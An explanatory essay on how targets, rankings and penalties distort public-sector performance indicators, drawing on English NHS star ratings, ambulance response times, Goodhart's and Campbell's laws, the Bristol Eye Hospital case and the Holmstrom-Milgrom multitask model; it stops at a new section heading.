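# How targets and penalties distort sets of performance indicators used for governance

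## How government by indicators works

Government by indicators means steering organisations through numbers that stand for their performance, with rewards or sanctions for the people in charge. In England, for example, the government wanted ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of calls about life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. Few services managed it until 2002, when the government began to rate them publicly on this figure, and reported performance then rose sharply. The health inspectorate later examined the recorded response times and found signs that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" them. In some services, the recorded times clustered just under 8 minutes.

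Soviet planners ran state enterprises by production targets for about 60 years, until the system collapsed in 1991. Western governments took up the same basic approach from the 1980s. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) names New Zealand as the pioneer of setting targets across a whole government. In Britain, Tony Blair's Labour government attached targets to departmental budgets from 1998. From 2001 it also gave hospitals in England, and later every kind of National Health Service (NHS) organisation, an annual rating of zero to three stars.

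### The control loop

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe government by indicators as a version of homeostatic control, which is how a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. The ruler, which may be a ministry, a regulator or a head office, specifies the desired results in advance and in measurable form. A monitoring system compares performance with that specification. The comparison then leads to consequences meant to push performance back towards the specification. Without these consequences, managers could ignore the statistics.

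Publication is one such consequence, since it brings managers credit or shame. A ruler can also give bonuses and renewed contracts to managers who hit their targets, dismiss those who miss them, send more money to high performers, or grant them "earned autonomy", meaning less inspection and oversight. The star ratings combined several of these rewards and penalties. Each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) received one score based on about 50 kinds of target and indicator, and a trust that failed on a few "key targets" got no stars. In the first year, twelve hospitals got no stars. The Secretary of State for Health called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

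Sanctions of this kind are easier to announce than to apply. Bevan and Hood point out that dismissing public managers was difficult even in the later Soviet Union, that giving extra money to the best performers conflicts with the argument that the weakest need it most, and that earned autonomy gives regulators a lot of discretion.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hospitals improve when their reputation is at risk. Bevan and Hamblin describe a Wisconsin study by Judith Hibbard and colleagues that used a report ranking 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. The researchers compared hospitals whose results were made public, hospitals whose managers alone received a report, and hospitals that received none. Those whose results were public made significantly greater efforts to improve. Patients did not leave the low-rated hospitals, and managers had not expected them to; the managers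 acted because they feared for their hospital's reputation. From 1984, Scotland's health service published clinical results in a form designed not to embarrass anyone, and hospital staff rarely used them. But the Scottish reports also had poor data and little publicity, so the absence of shame may not fully explain why staff rarely used them.

Bevan and Hood argue that the loop depends on two assumptions. One is that the measured part can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche, after the figure of speech. Within the ruler's priority areas, good measures usually exist for a small share of the work. A larger share has imperfect measures, which raise false alarms or miss real failures, and the rest has no usable data. The ruler has to assume that neither these gaps nor anything outside the priority areas matters. These omissions can matter a great deal. Very high mortality among children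 who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary became a national scandal, yet such deaths would not have lowered a hospital's star rating.

The other assumption is that most managers are "saints", who report their own failures, or "honest triers", who do not volunteer bad news but do not fiddle the figures either, and that targets will not make them dishonest. Bevan and Hood thought it unsafe to assume the latter in England, because an honest organisation next to a dishonest one learns that honesty puts it at a disadvantage. Much of the data also came from the organisations that the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically.

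### Indicators, targets, penalties and gates

An *indicator* is a number used to represent an aspect of performance, such as the share of emergency calls that ambulances reach within 8 minutes. A *target* is a level that an indicator must reach by a set date. The target for these calls was 75 per cent by March 2001.

With a *change measure*, the ruler judges an indicator against its earlier value rather than a fixed level. A school district uses one when it pays a contractor according to how much each pupil's test score has risen. An *error penalty* is a sanction for events that should not happen, such as deaths, escapes or wrong answers.

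The newest of these devices is the *deployment gate*, used in artificial intelligence. It is a rule that lets a developer release an AI model, or release it without extra safeguards, only if the model's test results meet stated conditions. Like the ambulance regime, it has a result specified beforehand, a measurement, and a consequence, which here is permission to release the model.

### Poor measures, gaming and misreporting

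An indicator can mislead even when nobody tries to exploit it. The 8-minute standard is based on the need to reach people whose hearts have stopped, but cardiac arrests outside hospital make up under 5 per cent of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*. For most other patients, the standard might be a weak guide to good care even if every service recorded every call honestly. Recording may also be crude for reasons unrelated to the target. Bevan and Hamblin show that one service's response times bunched at every whole minute because staff entered many of them by hand to the nearest minute.

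*Gaming* means meeting the indicator while defeating its purpose, sometimes by changing what people do. A voter gave Blair an example during the 2005 election campaign. Because the government wanted general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours, patients in many places could no longer book further ahead than that. Someone who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to wait and try again. A general practice that did this could keep accurate records, and an auditor who checked them would find no fault.

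*Misreporting* is the form of gaming that changes the record but not performance. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, reported that nine NHS trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. According to Bevan and Hood, the cases ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation. The first is closer to poor recording than to fraud. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to establish what the staff knew and intended in each case.

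When the figures show that an organisation has met its targets, central government may be unable to tell how well it is performing. Bevan and Hood argue that performance may be good throughout, or good where it is measured and unacceptably poor elsewhere. They argue that staff may also have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and concealed the fact. In 2004/05, for example, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in hospital emergency departments, but only 77 per cent reported this in a patient survey. Auditors had found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time. These weaknesses, false entries and errors in patients' memories might each account for part of the gap, but the contribution of each cannot be determined from the two percentages alone.

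The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Choosing a better indicator does not stop a clerk from falsifying it, and auditing the records would not change the 48-hour appointment book. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, likewise treats choosing metrics closer to the true goal as related to, but distinct from, the other difficulties of measurement.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

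Two statements from the 1970s have become the standard references for these troubles, usually in a looser sense than their authors gave them.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) explains where his law came from. Around 1970 he and his colleagues estimated how much money people and firms would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates would be enough to keep it in check. The new regime began in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held up for narrow money. Goodhart's explanation is that banks, now free to compete, offered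 much better rates on deposits. Some customers may have found it profitable to borrow money and deposit it straight back in a bank.

He noticed something similar abroad. Estimates of this kind went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, but the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. For a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975 he turned the observation into what he calls a jocular footnote. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original formulation: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. (Bevan and Hood connect the law with the failure of money-supply targets in the 1980s, but the footnote is older.)

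In this first sense, the law is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without anyone cheating. Banks competed for deposits, as the reform had encouraged them to do. The relationship failed because it was based on how banks and their customers behaved under the old rules.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about evaluating public programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. He stated two laws, now known together as Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

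Campbell's police example shows how pressure over an indicator can distort both the number and the process it is meant to measure. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, which made the rate misleading. Campbell also cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, including some that Skolnick believed the burglar had not committed. Pressure over the clearance rate had therefore begun to affect the sentences that courts handed out.

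Campbell supported his claim about the use of indicators with a comparison from Chicago. The city's voting had elaborate precautions and its census very few, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal and limited the laws, at least provisionally, to the United States, although he then found the same problem described in writing on Soviet industry.

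The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Strathern (1997), not Goodhart, wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the audit of British universities. She was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that her sentence referred to examination performance.

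Her version is easier to remember than the other two but cruder, because its popular wording suggests that a measure goes abruptly from sound to useless. Under Campbell's laws, the pressure on an indicator grows by degrees as it is used more. The ambulance case does not support the idea of an abrupt change, since ambulances did become faster even after allowing for the false entries. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have explained Goodhart's law in so many ways that its meaning may be ambiguous.

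### Why rulers use indicators all the same

Governments keep using indicators despite their well-known faults partly because they have too many organisations to supervise directly. By the mid-2000s the English rating system covered about 600 organisations, and no ministry could watch the work inside all of them. Bevan and Hood regard some form of indirect control as necessary in any complex system. Indicators also appealed to many of the managers judged by them, because a published target at least made clear what the government wanted. The alternative they knew was what Bevan and Hood call a double bind, in which a manager must pursue conflicting and partly unstated objectives and so fails whatever he does.

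Other ways of running public services have had problems too. For decades British governments trusted doctors, managers and officials to serve the public as well as their resources allowed, and usually gave failing organisations more money. Bevan and Hamblin argue that this trust allowed a series of scandals in the English health service, which came to light in 1998, to go on for as long as they did. In the 1990s a Conservative government tried competition between hospitals. But a market imposes discipline by letting bad hospitals close, and ministers could not allow that because they were answerable for local access to care. Governments have also tried direct orders from the centre and special grants for particular activities many times, and Bevan and Hood find these far from problem-free.

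There is also evidence that targets with consequences change the reported figures. After devolution, the four countries of the United Kingdom ran similar health services under different regimes, and only England published star ratings. At the end of March 2003, virtually no patients in England were recorded as having waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. These are reported figures, and Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the English improvement was genuine or how much gaming had offset it elsewhere in the service. Even so, a minister comparing the four countries would have had reason to prefer the English method.

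Bevan and Hamblin accept that star ratings encouraged gaming, but they think a system that gave managers no incentive to game it would do little to improve the service, because managers would be unlikely to take it seriously. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a government that wants its measurements to influence managers should build defences against gaming into the system from the start.

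## How indicators and their distortions have been classified

To defend against gaming, a government has to know what kind to expect. Researchers have classified indicators by what the government compares them with, what it uses them for, and what happens to people who do badly on them. They have also classified the distortions, in overlapping lists where the same word sometimes has different meanings.

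### Classifications of indicators

Carter, Day and Klein divide indicators into three types in *How Organisations Measure Success* (1992), which is based on two years of field research in British government and private business. Prescriptive indicators are tied to targets, descriptive indicators record change, and proscriptive indicators count things that should not happen in a well-run organisation, such as complaints or escapes.

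The three types of indicator in this classification are compared to dials, tin-openers and alarm bells. Prescriptive indicators are like dials, because anyone who knows the correct reading can see at once whether performance is good or bad. Descriptive indicators are like tin-openers, because a change such as a rise in hospital deaths has to be investigated before it can be explained. Proscriptive indicators are like alarm bells, which should stay silent and call for action when they ring.

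The descriptive type covers two situations that give managers very different incentives. A hospital may record its death rate every year merely to see how it moves, or a ministry may judge the hospital on that movement. The death rate is a change measure only in the second case, which is also the only case where a manager gains much by influencing how fast it moves. The type therefore depends on how people use the number. Carter and colleagues similarly wrote that indicators have "a variety of uses depending on their purpose and location" (quoted in Micheli, 2007, *The drivers and purposes of performance measurement*, a doctoral thesis on local services in England).

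Hood (2007), in *Public Service Management by Numbers*, classifies the ways of managing by numbers as targets, rankings and intelligence. A target compares performance with a fixed standard, and a ranking compares it with the performance of other organisations. Intelligence is background information that managers, ministers or patients may consult, without any rule for turning it into a judgement of performance.

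Rankings have no counterpart among Carter and colleagues' three types. They give a hospital a reason to keep a successful method to itself, because it can reduce its deaths and still fall in the ranking if other hospitals reduce theirs faster. One measure can also belong to two of Hood's categories. In England the 8-minute ambulance standard was a target, and it also fed into the star ratings, which ranked whole organisations. Hood suggests that such composite rankings were a key part of what made English practice distinctive.

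In *Why Measure Performance?* (2003), Robert Behn, a specialist in public management at Harvard, lists eight reasons managers measure performance: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. He regards improvement as the only real purpose and the other seven as means to it, and he admits that the length of the list is somewhat arbitrary. His main claim is that each purpose needs a different kind of measure, so no single measure can serve them all.

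To evaluate an agency, for instance, a manager needs to know its outcomes (its effects on people) and its costs, and to allow for outside influences such as the economy. To control the agency, the manager needs rules about inputs, such as a curriculum that teachers must follow, and a check on who has complied. For budgeting, the manager needs efficiency, which is outcomes or outputs (the work an agency turns out) divided by their full cost, but Behn notes that few governments know the full cost. Motivation works best with output figures that arrive almost immediately and are compared with a production target. To promote itself, an agency needs figures that citizens easily understand and care about. To celebrate, it needs occasional goals hard enough to be worth celebrating.

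Learning and improvement require more information. To learn, managers need figures broken down finely enough to show where results differ from what they expected. To improve, they also need to know which changes in day-to-day operations affect the results. Behn calls this looking inside the "black box", because figures on an agency's inputs and outputs can show that it is doing badly without showing why. In his example, a fire department misses its targets. The city could cut the department's budget, raise it or replace the chief, but the performance figures don't contain the facts needed to choose correctly.

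Other lists of purposes are shorter. Significance's *Hospital league tables* sets out three from a Royal Statistical Society working party: finding out what works, identifying how competent particular people or organisations are, and holding ministers to account. Micheli's four are central control, public accountability, comparison between organisations, and managers' own use. In the English police and health services, he found that measurement systems were expected to serve too many of these purposes at once, which confused local staff about their priorities. He also found that some organisations compared themselves with others voluntarily in order to improve, some because an outside body compelled them, and some defensively, to prove that they were doing well. Compelled and defensive comparisons were the most prominent in the English public sector.

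China's system for evaluating cadres, the officials who run its local governments, classifies targets as soft, hard or veto according to their consequences for the official. Soft targets count for little in an official's assessment. Hard targets, often economic ones such as tax revenue, have more influence on bonuses and promotion. Veto targets have typically covered birth control and public order, and failing one cancels the official's successes elsewhere. All three categories can contain the same kind of indicator with the same kind of fixed level, so this classification is independent of the others.

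### Classifications of distortion

In 1995 the economist Peter Smith drew up a list of eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector:

- Tunnel vision: managers concentrate on what the scheme measures and neglect the rest.
- Suboptimisation: each unit pursues its own narrow objectives at the expense of the whole organisation.
- Myopia: managers pursue short-term results at the expense of long-term ones.
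- Measure fixation: staff pursue the indicator instead of the purpose behind it.
- Misrepresentation: staff alter the figures, so that reported performance differs from real performance.
- Misinterpretation: the people in charge draw the wrong conclusion from figures that may be accurate.
- Gaming: managers change their behaviour for strategic advantage, for example by doing less well this year to get an easier target next year.
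- Ossification: a rigid system of measurement discourages new ways of working.

Smith uses "gaming" more narrowly than usual. The usual sense also covers misrepresentation (misreporting) and much of measure fixation. His list also includes problems that aren't tricks. Misinterpretation is a mistake by the ruler, and ossification can set in even when everyone follows the rules honestly.

Bevan and Hood use a shorter list of three effects, each caused by a particular feature of a target system. The *ratchet effect* occurs when this year's results determine next year's target, which gives a manager who could do much better a reason to hold back. The *threshold effect* comes from the cut-off. Organisations below it try to get just over, and those well above it have no reason to stay there, so results crowd together on the passing side. *Output distortion* comes from gaps in measurement, which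 let organisations improve measured work by sacrificing unmeasured work. It is close to Smith's tunnel vision.

Misreporting can produce the first two effects and make the third unnecessary. The cluster of ambulance times just under 8 minutes shows a threshold effect, and false entries can create such a cluster without any ambulance arriving sooner. Likewise, a factory manager can hold back production or hide part of it from the planners. But a manager who falsifies the measured results has less need to move staff away from unmeasured work.

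Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, each describing a different way an indicator can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. Three of the four require no dishonesty.

The regressional variant concerns chance. A hospital's recorded death rate reflects both its lasting quality and its luck that year, so a ruler who picks out the hospitals with the lowest rates partly picks out the lucky ones. If quality and luck are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gap between a hospital's underlying rate and the average is

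recorded gap × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance between hospitals in their underlying rates and N is the variance due to luck. When the two are equal, a hospital that records a death rate one percentage point below average is, on average, only half a point better underneath.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among ordinary hospitals, a lower death rate may well indicate better care, but a rate of almost zero probably means that the hospital does not admit very sick people. In the causal variant, the indicator is correlated with the goal but does not affect it. For example, good management may lead to both complete case notes and few deaths. If a ministry then orders every hospital to complete its case notes, the notes will become more complete, but deaths may not fall.

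Only the adversarial variant involves other people exploiting the indicator for their own aims. Most of the distortions on Smith's list and all of those on Bevan and Hood's are adversarial. The other variants matter because they limit what a ruler can achieve by catching cheats. Even if no hospital misreported or manipulated its death rate, a prize for the lowest rate would still partly reward luck.

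### One death rate, four uses

The same indicator can create different temptations. For example, surgeons at a hypothetical hospital perform 500 heart operations a year, and 15 of the patients die within 30 days, a death rate of 3 per cent.

Suppose first that the ministry sets a *target* death rate of no more than 3 per cent for the year ending in March. If 15 patients have died by the beginning of March, one more death will take the hospital over the limit. Its managers then have a reason to postpone the riskiest operations until April and do safer ones instead. A hospital with a rate of 2 per cent gains nothing under the target by reaching 1 per cent, and one with a rate of 6 per cent may decide that it cannot meet the target and stop trying. If the ministry counts only deaths inside the hospital, any hospital can improve its figure by transferring dying patients elsewhere.

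Using the death rate as a *change measure* tempts managers to improve slowly. Suppose the ministry wants each hospital to cut its rate by a tenth every year, and a new surgical routine would reduce one hospital's annual deaths from 15 to 10. If the managers introduce it everywhere this year, they pass easily but must get down to 9 deaths next year, with no further improvement available. If they introduce it in half the operating theatres this year and the rest next year, they pass in both years. The delay causes two or three avoidable deaths in the first year. Managers also have a reason to make the starting year look bad. Chance alone can easily move the annual total by more than the required cut.

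Unlike the target, an *error penalty* attaches consequences to every death. Suppose each death after surgery leads to an outside inquiry into the surgeon. Ten patients arrive who each have a 20 per cent risk of dying if the surgeon operates and a 50 per cent risk if nobody does. If the surgeon operates on all ten, about two will die, leading to about two inquiries. If the surgeon refuses them all, about five will die, but none of these deaths will appear in the surgical record. Refusing therefore protects the surgeon, but about three more patients die. The penalty also gives staff a reason to hide a mistake after a death or blame the patient's condition, which may prevent their colleagues from learning from the mistake.

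When the death rate is used as *intelligence*, it goes to the hospital's own managers, who break it down by ward, type of operation and day of the week. They have little reason to falsify it, since they would mainly be misleading themselves. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the report of the Royal Statistical Society's working party, treats indicators in this way, describing them as "screening devices". On that view, a high death rate is a reason to examine the case notes before judging the hospital. The main danger is that the figures are ignored, as Scotland's clinical reports were. Managers may also mistake a run of bad luck for bad surgery, or miss a real problem because they have too many figures to read. One English local authority told Micheli it had more than 1,000 indicators.

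The table lists the most likely forms of distortion for each use, with rankings added from Hood's classification. A hospital under enough pressure may resort to several of them.

| Use of the indicator | Distortion to expect | What a hospital might do about its death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Threshold effect; output distortion | Postpone risky operations near the end of the year; stop improving once it is safely under the limit |
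| Change measure | Ratchet effect; an inflated starting point | Spread an improvement over several years |
| Error penalty | Avoidance of risky work; concealment | Refuse the sickest patients; blame deaths on other causes |
| Ranking | Refusal to share methods; effort spent on trivial differences | Keep a safer technique from its rivals |
| Intelligence | Neglect; misinterpretation | File the report unread, or blame a surgeon for bad luck |

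### Type or consequence

The table applies only when somebody cares about the result. All four countries of the United Kingdom had the same 8-minute target for ambulance services, but only England made it part of a public rating. Bevan and Hamblin report that only England met the target, and that services elsewhere missed it by so much that the English system would have publicly classed them as failing.

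A target therefore seems to have had much less effect on performance when it carried no serious consequence. The English figures also included the "corrected" response times, so the regime that produced faster ambulances also gave staff a stronger reason to falsify records. The comparison is weaker evidence on gaming than on performance because it does not establish how much misreporting occurred in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The four health services also differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that the consequence largely determines how hard people try to meet a target, honestly or not.

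The consequence can be unofficial. Micheli draws on resource dependence theory, which explains organisations' behaviour by their need for money and other resources that outsiders control. According to this theory, a local service with secure funding will give little attention to its funder's indicators, while one that depends on short-term grants may devote disproportionate effort to them. Two services could therefore feel very different pressure from the same target under the same rules. However, Micheli also cites a study of American government agencies by Cavalluzzo and Ittner, who found that measurement systems built to satisfy outsiders influenced behaviour inside the agency less than systems the agency built for its own needs.

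The invented hospital suggests that classifying indicators by type is useful even when the consequence is the same. Suppose its chief executive faced one of three rules, under which she would lose her job for missing the target, for failing to improve by a tenth, or for a single death. The first rule would encourage her to manage the weeks before the deadline, the second to hold back improvements, and the third to turn away the sickest patients at any time of year. An auditor would have to look in different places for each. The most reasonable reading is that type mainly determines the form of the distortion and consequence mainly determines its amount. The ambulance comparison supports the claim about consequence. The claim about type rests here on reasoning about incentives, and a direct test would have to change the type while keeping the consequence constant.

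Type and consequence are also hard to separate. By definition, an error penalty includes a sanction and intelligence has no verdict attached, so these two rows of the table differ partly in consequence. China's veto targets are ordinary targets, but they carry such heavy sanctions that an official may treat them much like error penalties and put avoiding failure ahead of everything else.

Managers may also react to a consequence before anyone has announced it. Behn argues that people can and will use almost any performance measure to evaluate an agency, whatever its original purpose, and that this possibility alarms many public managers. For example, if a surgeon's death rates are still used only for internal learning but she suspects they will appear in a league table in a few years, she has some reason to be careful about which patients she accepts.

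## Why effort moves to what is scored

A manager whose job depends on one number will usually have staff spend more time improving it. Unless the staff work longer hours, that time has to come from something else, and whether the public gains or loses depends largely on what they do less of.

### What the star ratings left out

Bevan and Hood object that using targets means treating the measured part of the work as the whole. In English health care, waiting times seemed the most likely to be a good measure. Crude death rates and readmission rates were imperfect measures, and there was no usable data on much of what treatment did for patients. The ratings also left out work that was not among the government's priorities.

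Even waiting times were less reliable than they looked. Bevan and Hood report that in 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited health service spending, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19. Some ambulance services classed under 10 per cent of their emergency calls as life-threatening and others over 50 per cent, so the same response-time target covered very different sets of patients.

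If performance on what the ratings measured reflected overall performance, hospitals with more stars would also tend to do better at what the ratings left out. Rowan and colleagues tested this assumption directly for adult critical care and found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of that care. The study covers only one kind of care, and it doesn't show whether the targets made unmeasured care worse. For that we need a case where meeting a target took something away from other patients.

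### The Bristol Eye Hospital

The best-known case became public through *On target?* (2003), a report on government targets by MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee. The government had set a target for how long patients waited for a first outpatient appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. Richard Harrad, clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital, told the MPs that the hospital had met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups.

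In BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003), Harrad said that the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month and that some patients had waited 20 months past their planned date. Over two years, 25 patients had lost vision because of late follow-ups. Most had glaucoma or diabetes, which can gradually destroy sight if nobody monitors them. One was an elderly deaf woman who went completely blind while the hospital repeatedly postponed her glaucoma appointment.

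The number 25 comes from incident forms that staff filled in, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. There is no comparable figure from before the target, and the number does not account for new patients who may have kept their sight because a doctor saw them sooner. Tony Wright, who chaired the committee, complained in a Commons debate (Hansard, 2004) that the number grew from tens to hundreds and then to thousands as the story spread in the press.

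Harrad told the BBC that targets were "not in themselves a bad thing" but had come with no extra resources. Later evidence supports him on the shortage. RCOphth (2018), the professional body for eye doctors, cited the Bristol figures when it described a crisis that was continuing 15 years later. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in health care, has since examined the case of a 34-year-old woman who lost sight after delayed glaucoma appointments. But follow-ups have also remained largely unmeasured. In 2016 the health department told an MP, in an answer reproduced by UKPOL's *Tulip Siddiq* (2016), that hospitals did not have to record postponed appointments and that it had not assessed how postponements affected patients' sight. RCOphth (2025) still found no specific waiting targets for follow-ups and no regular publication of the data. The shortage probably forced some patients to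 wait, with the target influencing which ones.

A ministry looking only at the figures for new patients could not have seen any of this. A clinic would have reported the same success as Bristol if it had treated everyone well, given new patients hurried and useless first appointments, or falsified the dates. An auditor checking the dates of first appointments would catch only the false entries. The MPs learned about the follow-ups because a doctor told them.

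Wright also reported that almost all the people running public services who spoke to his committee said targets gave them focus. The chief constable of Thames Valley Police said that a campaign against street robbery had "completely energised the organisation". This focus also draws effort from other work, so its overall benefit depends on whether the gain on the measured work exceeds the loss elsewhere.

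### A model of divided effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this question its standard mathematical form. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond to incentives. The usual explanation was risk, since a worker whose pay depends on a noisy measure is partly paid for luck. They added that most jobs involve several tasks. In their leading example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

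In a simplified version of their model, the teacher chooses an amount of effort a1 for tested skills and a2 for untested skills. She chooses them to maximise

(m + b)·a1 + m·a2 − ½a1² − ½a2² − k·a1·a2.

Here m is how much she cares about each kind of work for its own sake, and b is the reward for each unit of tested work. The squared terms make every extra unit of effort more tiring than the one before. In the last term, a positive k means that effort on one kind of work makes effort on the other more tiring.

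She stops adding effort to a task when another unit would cost her as much as it brings. This gives two equations, m + b = a1 + k·a2 and m = a2 + k·a1, with the solution

a1 = (m + b − k·m) / (1 − k²) and a2 = (m − k·(m + b)) / (1 − k²).

Let m = 1 and k = 0.5, and suppose society values untested work three times as much as tested work, so the value of her teaching is a1 + 3·a2.

| Reward b | Tested work a1 | Untested work a2 | Total effort | Value to society |
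|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a reward of 1, the teacher triples her tested work and increases her total effort by half, but the value of her teaching falls by a quarter. A head teacher who looked at the test results, or even at how hard she was working, would think the reward had succeeded.

Each unit of reward adds 1/(1 − k²) to tested work and takes k/(1 − k²) from untested work. If a unit of tested work is worth v1 and a unit of untested work is worth v2, the reward does good only when v1 is greater than k·v2. In the example, v1 is 1 and k·v2 is 1.5, so the reward does harm. The same reward would help if untested work were worth less than twice as much as tested work.

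Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same condition in a more general model that includes risk and counts the worker's effort as a cost. With the costs used here, their formula for the best reward is

b = (v1 − k·v2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²)),

where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the test scores. Luck makes the best reward smaller, but the sign depends on the competition between the tasks. In the example the best reward is actually negative, which would mean fining the teacher for good test results. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this fails if she can lower the results at no cost to herself, and that the best policy may then be no incentive at all, even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

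The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest when valuable unmeasured work competes closely with the measured work. If k is zero, rewarding tested work doesn't change the amount of untested work. If the tasks help each other, the reward can increase both: with k = −0.5, a reward of 1 raises untested work from 2 to 2.67. The argument also applies only if staff would do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. A teacher with m = 0 would do no untested work even without a bonus, so a bonus can't reduce it.

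The numerical example is also limited because the sum a1 + 3·a2 lets enough tested work make up for the complete absence of everything else. Once untested work has fallen to zero, a bigger reward can only increase tested work, and above a reward of about 1.67 the total value passes its starting level. This cannot happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects these entirely. A fixed fee is then best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Eye care is probably closer to the builder's case, since no number of first appointments would make up for never treating anyone afterwards.

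Tasks also compete especially strongly in an eye clinic with a fixed number of sessions, because each slot given to a new patient leaves one fewer for existing patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the extreme case in which a worker can move effort freely between tasks. If only one task is rewarded, the worker stops doing the other, so an employer who wants both but can measure only one has to reward neither.

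One remedy is to measure the neglected work. In the example, if the school could reward both kinds of work at a rate of 1, the teacher would put 1.33 into each and their combined value would be 5.33, twice what it was without rewards. Propper and Wilson (2003) survey the public-sector evidence in *The use and usefulness of performance measures* and recommend a range of measures, rather than just one, for organisations with several aims. But the neglected work often lacks good measures. Bevan and Hood take Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis to mean that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will avoid significant distortion.

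#### Evidence for the model

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support in the fast-food industry. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they had a very strong incentive to sell, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission might run it down. Prendergast (1999) reviews the research on incentives and predicts more broadly that complex jobs will typically lack explicit performance pay. This evidence is indirect, since employers may have other reasons for paying fixed wages.

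A randomised trial in 230 Pakistani schools comes closer to a direct test. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives* (2022) compared teachers rewarded according to test scores, teachers rewarded according to a manager's appraisal, and teachers with neither incentive. Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes under test-based rewards than under appraisal. Teachers attended more under appraisal, and the quality of teaching fell under test-based rewards. These results largely match the model's predictions. The result for other outcomes compares the two schemes with each other, so it does not by itself prove that test-based rewards were worse than no incentive. It suggests, however, that an incentive can raise scores without the same damage if a manager can take account of the whole job.

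### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

Prendergast credits the multitask problem to Holmstrom and Milgrom and to George Baker, who published a related model in 1992. In Baker's model, the worker knows which action would do the most good in the circumstances, but the employer can reward only an imperfect measure of the results. The worker therefore concentrates on whatever raises the measure most. The measure may correlate well with value and still be a poor basis for pay if the actions that raise it do not also raise value.

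Education Next illustrates the difference with a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Because all the schools do it, those with higher scores are still generally those whose pupils have learned more. Scores therefore correlate highly with achievement, even though every pupil has lost three weeks of lessons to activities that build few lasting skills. A ministry that checked its indicator only by this correlation would miss the loss.

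Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula for how strong the incentive should be. Suppose a unit of effort on two tasks adds B1 and B2 to value, and μ1 and μ2 to the measure. If we leave out luck and competition between the tasks, the best reward per unit of the measure is

(B1·μ1 + B2·μ2) / (μ1² + μ2²).

When the measure responds to effort exactly as value does, the best reward rate is 1, and the worker should receive the full value of what he produces. If a unit of effort adds 1 to value and 3 to the measure in the first task, but 3 to value and 1 to the measure in the second, the best rate falls to 0.6. The worker then puts 1.8 units of effort into the first task and 0.6 into the more valuable second task. The gain, after subtracting the cost of his effort, is 36 per cent of what a perfectly aligned measure would allow. Changing the rate cannot recover the rest, because it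 alters how hard he works but not how he divides his effort.

### When the highest scores are mostly error

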